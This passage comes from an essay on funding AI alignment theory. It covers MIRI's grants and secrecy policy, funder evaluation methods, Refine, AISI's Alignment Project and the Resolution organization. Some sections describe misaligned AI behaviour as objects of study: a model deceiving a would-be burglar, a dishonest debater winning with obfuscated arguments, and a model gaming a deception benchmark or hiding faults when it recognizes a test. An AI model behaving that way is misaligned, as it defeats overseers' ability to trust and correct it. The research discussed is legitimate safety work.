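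Despite the 10% chance, Dewey did not recommend stopping, because hardly anyone else would do or fund this research. If it turned out to matter, a funder who had sustained it would have made a large difference. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that purpose, and he was ambivalent about funding an expansion of its theoretical work.

Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the rate it had rejected in 2016. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. The other reason was unrelated to the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy had made several other grants in the area by then, so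 it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

The advisers were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy had become much more confident only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. This is roughly how a funder should react if it expects most readers to be unimpressed whether or not the work is valuable, because one strong favourable opinion is then more informative than several unfavourable ones.

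One researcher's praise is weaker evidence the more researchers the funder asked. If each outstanding researcher has a 10% chance of loving a paper that leads nowhere, and ten of them read it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will love it. Open Philanthropy had been looking for such a researcher for some time. It also kept the reviewer anonymous, so other donors could not judge the opinion for themselves.

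A critic who found the 2016 review damning bet $1,000, at even odds, that the next review would be no more favourable. He lost, and the winner asked him to give the money to MIRI.

### Research that donors could not read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. Its researchers had also noticed that they avoided certain ideas in case these helped somebody build more powerful AI, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside.

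Soares illustrated the danger with two examples. Interval arithmetic tracks how large a computer's rounding errors could be but doesn't speed up other calculations, so publishing it is safe. Probability theory alone cannot classify a picture of a cat, but people used it to develop the machine learning that can. Soares did not know whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

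Soares also compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares wrote that most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. But Maxwell could write the equations only because he had read Faraday, and under MIRI's policy an outside researcher in Maxwell's position would have had nothing to read.

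Soares expected substantial drawbacks. He thought MIRI would get less outside criticism, find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and have more trouble raising money, because donors would not know whether the work was worth supporting. He accepted that progress would be visible mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Still, he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

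Within about two years, he said it had largely failed, and MIRI began winding most of it down. His confidence in 2018 had badly misled the donors who relied on it, though nothing suggests he was insincere. Those donors also had no way to see the failure coming.

The policy did not drive small donors away. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 people in the fundraiser it was running when it announced the policy, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. In 2016, when it published most of its work, its fundraiser brought in $589,248 from 251 people. Many other things changed between the two years, and the 2016 total may have been low because of Open Philanthropy's critical review, or because regular donors expected Open Philanthropy to cover the costs. Still, the figures suggest that secrecy does not automatically lose a programme its funding, and that people who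 already trusted MIRI's judgement were willing to give without seeing the results.

People who compared charities for other donors commonly weighed the number of papers an organization published in a year against its spending, which gives no credit for private work, however good. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), an annual comparison written for donors, raised a related concern about funders. One man was probably the most important source of money for this research. The reviewer thought he was probably also much better informed than the reviewer was, but that the field's vitality should not depend on one person, however good. Even a field with many founders and frameworks can in effect depend on one funder's judgment of them.

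Open Philanthropy changed its mind about MIRI in 2017 because of a reviewer's favourable opinion of logical induction, which was part of MIRI's older work on agent foundations. MIRI shifted its main effort to other research that same year, so much of the three-year grant probably paid for work the reviewer had never assessed. The grant was for general support, and MIRI was free to spend it that way. But a funder that gives general support on the strength of one paper is betting on the judgement of the people who run the organization.

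Funders can evaluate secret research to some extent. In 2016 MIRI showed logical induction privately to Dewey and Christiano before writing it up. A founder who worries about publishing can give similar confidential presentations every year, or deposit dated predictions with a third party who opens them later. Either would give donors more to judge by than the founder's enthusiasm.

### The methods open to a funder

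The record suggests what a funder can learn from each of the usual methods when the subject is a theory that few people understand:

| Method | What it can show | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Whether the proofs work and how hard they were to find | Says little about whether the research will help align an AI |
| A person's record | Whether someone has been right, or done good work, before | The earlier success may have needed a different ability |
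| Endorsement by researchers | Whether someone able to follow the theory finds it valuable | A funder who asks enough people will find an admirer |
| Prizes | Whether anyone can solve a stated problem | Somebody has to choose and state the problem first |
| Small renewable grants | Whether a programme does what its founder predicted | Useless if the renewal decision has no new evidence behind it |

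MIRI's case shows the weakness of relying on a person's record. Dewey and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a lot of credit for recognizing early that advanced AI could be dangerous. That took foresight and some courage, but recognizing a danger doesn't show that someone knows which mathematics will prevent it. A record should count for more when the past work closely resembles the proposed work.

Prizes suit modular problems because a stranger can win one without the funder judging the stranger's theory of alignment. Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI would have liked to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions, but only after it had money for a larger staff. That order makes sense for a founder who still has to work out which questions are worth asking, because a prize pays for answers and does little to support the years spent finding definitions.

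Endorsements raise the question of whose opinion should count. Wentworth has argued that ideas succeed in a research field when its median researcher likes them, and that the best researchers have much less influence. Before psychology's replication crisis, the best psychologists could recognize a badly designed study, but the median psychologist could not, so bad studies spread. Wentworth would rather alignment received no public funding, because he expects a large amount of government money to have the same effect there. Projects with little bearing on the problem would fill the field, their staff would become the experts whom officials consult, and anyone doing useful work would have to get past them.

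He thinks alignment is more exposed to this than medicine. Cancer researchers may waste a lot of money, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no equivalent check.

One critic answered that private grantmakers already decide mostly on superficial signs and rarely study the technical details. The critic also cited pure mathematics in France, where the state funds an unusual number of permanent positions and mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. Another participant objected that checking the proof is enough to judge work in mathematics, whereas an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI. That difference makes France a weak precedent for alignment theory, but Wentworth offered no direct evidence about public money and alignment either.

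His worry is partly about how a funder combines opinions, and simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose nine reviewers read each proposal, and one proposal in ten is good. Each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of supporting a good proposal and a 10% chance of supporting a bad one:

| Rule | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded | Share of grants that go to good proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
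| A majority must support it | 10% | 0.1% | 92% |
| One supporter is enough | 96% | 61% | 15% |

Out of 100 proposals, ten of them good, the majority rule funds about one, which is usually good, and misses the other nine. The single-supporter rule funds about 65, including nearly all ten good ones. A funder with little money has to accept something like the majority rule, but one with plenty of money that believes a single good theory would be worth a great deal should accept many failures. In Boudreau's grant competition, evaluators marked down highly novel proposals, and if alignment reviewers do the same, the majority rule will miss even more of the good ones.

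Funders differ in how much agreement they require among evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked several recommenders to state how much they would value additional money for each applicant, then used software that lets them take turns allocating it, so one enthusiast can be enough. The Long-Term Future Fund has relied more on the average score from a small group of managers. Both have funded Kosoy's work. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has also invited proposals on problems it lists. One of these, how to estimate rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, is close to ARC's research. Such a call helps ARC's outside collaborators more than it helps a founder whose problem no funder has listed yet.

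Small renewable grants let a funder delay most of the decision. Suppose a programme costs $3 million in total and has a 10% chance of working. Paying for everything at the start costs $30 million per expected success. The funder could instead pay $500,000 for the first year and then decide whether to pay the other $2.5 million. If the funder renews 80% of the programmes that would work and 30% of those that would not, the average cost per programme drops to about $1.4 million, the chance of success drops to 8%, and the cost per expected success drops to about $17 million. If the funder learns nothing in the first year and renews half of each kind, the cost per expected success rises to $35 million, more than paying for everything at the start.

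Short grants also have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. A mathematician may not leave a secure job for one year's salary, and a founder who must show results every year may choose only problems that can be finished in that time. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves.

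A funder can reduce both problems by agreeing with the founder at the start on what it will look at when the grant ends. Open Philanthropy told MIRI in 2016 that it wanted a stronger case within two or three years, but did not say what would count as one. Dewey was more specific when he said he wanted to see an early theoretical result explain or fix a problem in an existing AI system. A founder who considers that test unfair can propose another before taking the money, while neither side knows how the research will turn out.

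## Efforts to spread research over many approaches, and counts of who works on what

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who had written the long guide to infra-Bayesianism the year before, set out to produce new founders. He thought that no existing approach to alignment was a full solution and that the field needed many more people attacking the problem from different angles. His project, Refine, was a three-month research incubator at Conjecture, an AI company in London. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it.

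### Refine and the attempt to produce founders

Shimi reasoned that the clues to a hard problem are scattered, and that people's training affects which clues they notice. Wentworth approaches alignment like a statistical physicist, for example, and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist. Shimi also thought the history of science was evidence for relying on many partial attempts rather than a lone genius, although somebody might unify the attempts at the end.

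He blamed the shortage of new approaches on how people entered the field. Most newcomers learned from an established researcher and picked up that person's view of the problem. Others stayed out because they wrongly believed they first had to master mathematics, machine learning or the whole alignment literature. People who started alone got almost no feedback.

Refine therefore had no specialist mentors. Shimi advised everyone himself, as a generalist who could see something of value in most approaches. The five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on basic questions about alignment. Two already knew the field well. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and faults of each with Shimi, and then either developed the idea or wrote it up and moved on. Kosoy, Wentworth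 and three other established researchers agreed to look at some of the results.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme zero out of five against its goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, which were fairly close to established approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first. Together they had published about 25 posts. Those listed in Ruby and Bagiński's *Refine* include a proposal to treat AI safety like ordinary engineering safety and a method for comparing alignment proposals across risk scenarios. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

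Shimi wanted unusual people, but thought he had looked for them in predictable places. He had advertised on websites and discussion groups for effective altruists and rationalists, where he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also wanted people who could generate their own ideas, change their minds, start on alignment immediately, and put up with the hardships of independent research. Most of the five did well on these points, but each was weak on at least one. He wished he had spent more of the early weeks attacking existing ideas about alignment, because participants who understood the problem sooner would have got more out of his advice.

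Zero out of five is weak evidence about the method. If each participant had a 10% chance of founding a radically different agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. At 30% each, all five would still fail 17% of the time. Shimi also made his judgement only a few weeks after the programme ended, when few new agendas would have had time to develop.

Two of the five did help found organizations the next year. Tamsin Leake started Orthogonal, a group built around her own mathematical proposal for giving an AI a safe goal. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study how neural networks develop during training. They might have done the same without Refine, and Timaeus had several founders. Still, anyone evaluating a programme like this should check again after two or three years.

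Shimi did not run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of training new researchers, because it leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires. He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan for studying the problem directly and thought he was worse at building a field than most people who did it. Other training programmes had also grown since he conceived Refine. MATS, the best known, matches each participant with a mentor, which produces more people for existing agendas. He did not expect MATS to replace one part of Refine, its outreach to people with very different backgrounds.

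AFFINE began a similar effort in 2026 with its first seminar, an intensive retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment and finding new ways to frame them. Participants learned mostly by tutoring one another, so they depended less on any one mentor's view than Refine's participants had on Shimi's.

### Researchers from other disciplines, and neglected ideas

PIBBSS, which Nora Ammann co-founded before she took over Safeguarded AI, looks for the outsiders Refine missed. Originally named Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, it is now called Principles of Intelligence. Its fellowship pairs researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. An ecologist, for example, might know something about populations of competing agents that alignment theorists would otherwise have to rediscover.

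Shimi described PIBBSS as starting from what current alignment researchers expect to find useful. This makes it more likely that somebody will use a fellow's results, but less likely that a fellow will produce a framework nobody in the field would have thought to ask for. He found its first cohort more diverse than his own, although PIBBSS had trouble reaching the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. Part of the reason may be that sociologists have no obvious theorem to contribute, and mentors with mathematical training may not recognize what they can offer.

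AE Studio, an American software consultancy, tries to broaden alignment research by seeking out ideas rather than recruiting people. Since 2023 it has pursued what it calls "neglected approaches", proposals that each seem unlikely to succeed but that hardly anyone else is testing. One is "self-other overlap", which trains a model to represent other people internally in much the same way as it represents itself, in the hope that this will make it less likely to deceive them. In 2024 AE Studio tested this on a small language model, in a scenario where the model could mislead a would-be burglar about which room held something valuable. The share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% after the training.

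An experiment like this costs little and gives a quick answer, so AE Studio can test many ideas without needing a founder to devote ten years to each. But a simple scenario with a small model shows little about what a much more capable system would do. And a theory that needs years of work before it makes any prediction, as Kosoy's did, would look like a failure if judged this quickly. AE Studio's method therefore adds variety mostly among ideas that someone can turn into an experiment.

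An idea may also be neglected because several people looked at it, found a flaw and never published the flaw. AE Studio and similar groups could help by publishing their failures in enough detail that nobody has to repeat them.

### Writing questions for strangers

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also sought a variety of approaches. It wrote questions about alignment in the language of other disciplines and offered to pay specialists to work on them through a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in all of 2024.

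"Obfuscated arguments" are a good example of a problem that an outsider can work on. In the debate method for supervising advanced AI, two AI systems argue about a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method works only if honesty is the winning strategy. Geoffrey Irving, who later became AISI's chief scientist, hired Beth Barnes to test this with people when he worked at OpenAI. As he told the 80,000 Hours podcast, her debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but she did not find a way to prevent obfuscated arguments.

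The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument for a false answer. The honest debater could tell that something was wrong, but neither debater could find the mistake. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. If the judge has time to check only one step, a guess has a 1% chance of exposing the mistake. The dishonest debater can then ask why, if there is a flaw, nobody can point to it.

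A complexity theorist would see this as a question about what a weak verifier can learn from two strong but limited provers, a kind of question many people have spent their careers on. In forum comments about a newer version of debate, Irving listed the conditions it needs to work. For example, the debaters must be able to use the same mental shortcuts, and the one making the argument must know how to correctly answer questions about each of its claims. A mathematician can try to remove one of these conditions, or prove it necessary, without an opinion on whether AI will be dangerous.

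Someone still had to recognize the mathematical problem in a failed experiment with human debaters, and Irving could do so because he had worked on debate for years. Researchers can answer the Alignment Project's questions separately, but compiling the list depends on a handful of people at AISI who know both alignment and the outside disciplines.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most grants were expected to be between £50,000 and £1 million, for work in fields such as economics, cryptography, cognitive science and game theory.

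OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to an independent alignment research fund. In BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company argued that progress toward AGI might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so it was worth supporting research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop scaling. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects AISI chose. That protects the projects from OpenAI's preferences, but all 60 still had to pass the same selection process.

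The grants are too recent for a fair judgement of the theory. A team that started in February 2026 had worked for about eight months by October, less time than many mathematicians need to finish a paper. Continuity is the more immediate problem. In February the government expected a second round to open that summer, but AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Part of the reason may be that Irving and several members of the alignment team left in June to start a new organization. Sixty teams at dozens of institutions look far less fragile than one founder with two colleagues, but the group that supplies their research questions may be just as easy to lose.

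Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made a similar call in February 2025. It listed 21 areas of technical research and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants began with a statement of at most 300 words, so people the funder didn't know could find out with little effort whether it was interested. Most of the areas were experimental, such as testing how models behave under pressure or examining their internal workings, and only a few were theoretical. A call like this spreads money across many teams, but 300 words are too few for a founder to explain a new idea of what the problem is.

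### Ten problems that AI could work on

Some modular problems no longer need an outside human researcher, because AI agents can work on them. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors reported that agents doing automated alignment research found ways to mitigate all ten of the measurable alignment failures in their study.

This kind of work is much easier when results can be measured. Suppose an AI makes 300 attempts to fix a problem, each with a 1% chance of success. On average three will succeed, and there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If the problem has a score that everyone trusts, a computer can test all 300 attempts and pick out the successes, so nobody has to predict which ideas are promising or read the bad ones.

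Now suppose there is no score, and a human expert has to judge the proposals. She accepts every good one, but also 5% of the bad ones. From 300 attempts, she will accept on average three good proposals and about 15 bad ones, so an accepted proposal has about a one in six chance of being right. Running 3,000 attempts would give her ten times as much to read and leave those odds unchanged.

A score can also be wrong if, for example, researchers measure deception with a set of test questions and an AI that tries thousands of changes finds one that improves the answers to those questions but leaves the model just as deceptive elsewhere. Ten out of ten is therefore an impressive result for repairing faults that researchers can already detect, but it is weaker evidence about faults that appear only in systems more capable than today's, or that a model hides when it recognizes a test.

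Much of alignment theory is at an even earlier stage, because nobody has stated the problem precisely. For instance, ARC has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate, so an AI cannot search for such an estimate and have a computer check whether it qualifies. An AI could propose a hundred definitions overnight, but Christiano and his colleagues would have to read them and decide which one captures what they meant.

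When people had to prove every theorem themselves, a founder who had the right definitions still needed years of help to work out their consequences. With AI doing more of the proving, Kosoy or Wentworth might get that help without first raising money for a third researcher. The few people who can turn a vague worry into a precise problem would then become more valuable, unless AI learns to do that too.

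### Resolution: several research directors in one organization

Resolution, which Irving and his colleagues left AISI to start, is the largest attempt to organize alignment theory around a portfolio of approaches. They founded it with researchers from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because a formal verification start-up was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Jack Clark of Anthropic introduced it to his readers as a collection of under-resourced research bets and used its slogan, "Alignment is not on track", as his headline (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*).

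Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that an AI which behaves well under testing will also behave well when nobody can test it. Its founders know of no single line of research that is very likely to provide them, so they intend to pursue several:

- Scalable oversight asks how weaker judges can supervise stronger AI, for example through debate.
- Learning theory studies what neural networks learn and when they learn it.
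- Heuristic arguments are ARC's subject, the estimation of what a network will do without running it on samples.
- Game theory includes agent foundations and the design of rules that reward honest behaviour.
- Research on "personas" looks for simple patterns in how a model's character varies.

The list may change, because it depends on who Resolution can hire. A handful of research directors will each have a lot of freedom to choose their area's problems, culture and staff, and will report to Irving. The founders say they want to keep what makes small teams succeed, including "opinionated leadership". Each division could therefore be organized around its director's vision, which would make Resolution resemble a small field with many founders.

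Everyone at Resolution talks to each other every week, unlike in a field of separate groups. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six exchanges. Resolution's founders expect its research areas to fill gaps in one another. For example, a debate protocol might be safe whenever both AI systems play the best possible strategy, but training might never reach that strategy, and learning theory could show whether it does. Similarly, Timaeus's work might identify when in training intervention has most effect but not what behaviour to aim for, which research on oversight could supply.

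If the founders are right, researchers with their own visions speed each other up more often than Soares thought, at least when they share an office. So far, the founders have offered plausible ways to combine their work and their own good experience of working together. A theorem that required work from both groups would be better evidence.

Working together also helps with judging ideas produced by AI. Resolution plans to automate much of its research and to check the results with both theory and experiments. In the earlier example, an expert accepted three good proposals and 15 bad ones. If an experiment also rejects 95% of the bad proposals, independently of her judgement, fewer than one bad proposal survives on average, and about 80% of the accepted ones are good. If the experiment tends to miss the same mistakes she does, the improvement will be much smaller. Resolution's founders doubt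 that automation will work in time. They note that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' judgement about what to work on.

#### A large grant, decided quickly

Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution up to $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. Kosoy's team of two spent about $400,000 in a year, so the base grant would support them for about 270 years at that rate.

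The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving had commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's papers before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016. Resolution had no papers of its own to review, so the funder must have relied heavily on the records of Resolution's founders. Those records are good. Irving helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, and Murfet has connected pure mathematics to experiments on models with a billion parameters. But the conditions on the last $52 million, as Resolution describes them, concern its growth, so it could meet them without producing a useful theorem.

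Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder for now. If Coefficient Giving loses confidence in Resolution, several research programmes could lose their funding at once, whereas separate groups might have had different donors. Resolution can pass on a small part of the grant to outsiders, and its founders promise to argue for smaller groups to funders. They also admit that they may make it harder for those groups to hire, because experienced alignment researchers are scarce. They do not currently plan to take on people who need a lot of mentoring, so Resolution will do little to replace the researchers it recruits from elsewhere.

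Irving told 80,000 Hours that, in a good outcome, Resolution might identify an obstacle to one of the AI companies' methods, prove in a simplified setting that one algorithm fails and another succeeds, and confirm this with small experiments. The companies could then try the better algorithm on their own systems. Other specialists could check each step.

He and his colleagues would also consider it useful to show that alignment is very hard, and they stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they can say so loudly. That aim is honourable, but it makes the organization harder to judge, because a group that finds no solution may have discovered a real obstacle or may just have failed. Funders should ask for obstacles that other people can verify, such as a proof that no method of a certain kind can work.

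#### Richard Ngo's complaint

Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, accepted a job doing agent foundations research at Resolution in 2026, but Resolution then withdrew the offer. Ngo said that its leaders feared his public political statements would make it harder to hire other researchers, and that Irving was particularly concerned about academics new to alignment.

Ngo also thinks that ideas from economics, sociology and politics can improve theories of agents, and that the most productive places for research encourage unusual thinking. He now doubts that Resolution will be one of them. If Resolution mainly wants people to work on directions that somebody has already scoped out, he considers that fairly reasonable and thinks ARC does the same. But he worries that Resolution has so much money that it could become the centre of principled alignment research while tolerating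 only a narrow range of thought.

Ngo reports that Irving told him he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing statements. One online commenter defended the decision as a way to make Resolution more diverse, since academics from outside the field might otherwise stay away. The founders had also said at the launch that their list of research areas was not fixed, and had invited people to get in touch about other promising ones.

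The episode is poor evidence that Resolution's research is narrowly scoped, because its leaders offered Ngo a job on foundational questions, knowing he was controversial, and withdrew the offer because of his politics. It does illustrate a drawback of putting many programmes in one organization. In a field of separate groups, a researcher whom one group rejects can apply to another, where the first group's concerns about its reputation do not matter. If Resolution employs most of the senior theorists, its hiring decisions will affect what the whole field studies.

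### Who is working on what?

People need to know how varied alignment research is before they can judge whether it needs more variety. In early 2024, AE Studio surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. Few thought current research was on track to solve alignment before someone built AGI, and most did not agree that existing work covered the space of plausible approaches.

AE Studio had a stake in the second answer, because it was already promoting neglected approaches. Respondents could also give that answer while disagreeing about what the field neglects. Kosoy might say learning theory and an interpretability researcher might say interpretability, but a survey would record them as agreeing. The answer is a reason to look for gaps, but a funder would still have to find out where they are.

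The surveys of the field that Gavin Leech and his colleagues published in 2023 and 2025 are more concrete, because they give a rough number of full-time staff for many of the agendas. Comparisons between the two editions need care, though, because agendas appear, merge and change their names, and the reviewers have to decide where one ends and the next begins. When AISI's researchers and Timaeus joined forces in 2026, the number of independent groups fell even though nobody had to change subject. The staff estimates can also be wrong by a large proportion, since an error of one person in an estimate of three is an error of a third.

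*PSA*, a short LessWrong post from June 2026, claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. Its two authors, who work on AI safety but not on alignment, had met someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working on this problem. The exceptions they could name were ARC, probably Sequent, some people at Google DeepMind, and scattered academic and independent researchers. They wrote that most others in the community measured what models can do, studied misbehaviour, worked on policy or tried to keep untrustworthy systems under control. After the first replies, they called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they had no strong opinion about which work counts as alignment.

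The replies show how much the count depends on what qualifies as alignment work. One commenter thought a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, if this includes supervising models on hard tasks, reverse-engineering them, and studying how their training generalizes. The same person considered ARC's work some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, but thought it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. Another asked why ARC's ambitious and speculative form of interpretability counted when ordinary interpretability did not. People from CORAL, Geodesic Research and AE Studio said they worked on alignment too.

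| Who made the estimate | What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research, 2025 | Routine adjustment of existing models | More than 500 full-time staff |
| A commenter on *PSA* | Direct alignment work, including work on current models | A few hundred people |
| The post itself | Direct work on aligning superintelligence | Two named organizations, parts of a third, and some individuals |
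| Arb Research, 2025 | The learning-theoretic agenda | Three full-time staff |

These figures are compatible because they count different things. The disagreement over them is also smaller than it seems, since even the commenter who objected most strongly accepted that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work and methods that scale to more capable systems. The theoretical part of alignment is small under any definition a funder might prefer.

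Another commenter attributed this to a slump in theory. Five years earlier, many people had expected that building AGI would require understanding intelligence, and that the same understanding would help to align it. Companies then built very capable systems by adding data and computing power, with a lot of trial and error. Someone replied that ARC's project fits this situation well because its methods are meant for the kind of networks that companies now build. On that view, the slump is in theory that has no connection to neural networks.

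An example from the same discussion shows what theory adds. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it works, so people can solve a problem before they understand it. But someone who doesn't know about germs might not think to boil the first can. Appert could throw away a bad batch and start over, while people who want more alignment theory fear that the makers of a superintelligence will not be able to try again after a failure.

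Counting people by the label on their work is also less informative if, as Ngo argues in *What just happened?*, the line between alignment research and research that makes AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. He gives the example of WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Several OpenAI researchers who cared about alignment worked on it, partly because a model with access to sources might be more honest. Ngo says it was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

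Ngo has the same worry about Resolution, since a system that can do alignment research on its own would probably be good at other AI research too. He may be too harsh about people's motives in the WebGPT case, and he does not claim to know whether faster progress was bad overall. But a survey that counted the WebGPT team as alignment researchers in 2021 would have overstated the effort going into alignment. To judge how varied the field is, a funder should look at what each group is trying to find out and what result would make it stop. That takes longer than counting staff, and for the smallest theoretical programmes it still requires learning the founder's definitions.
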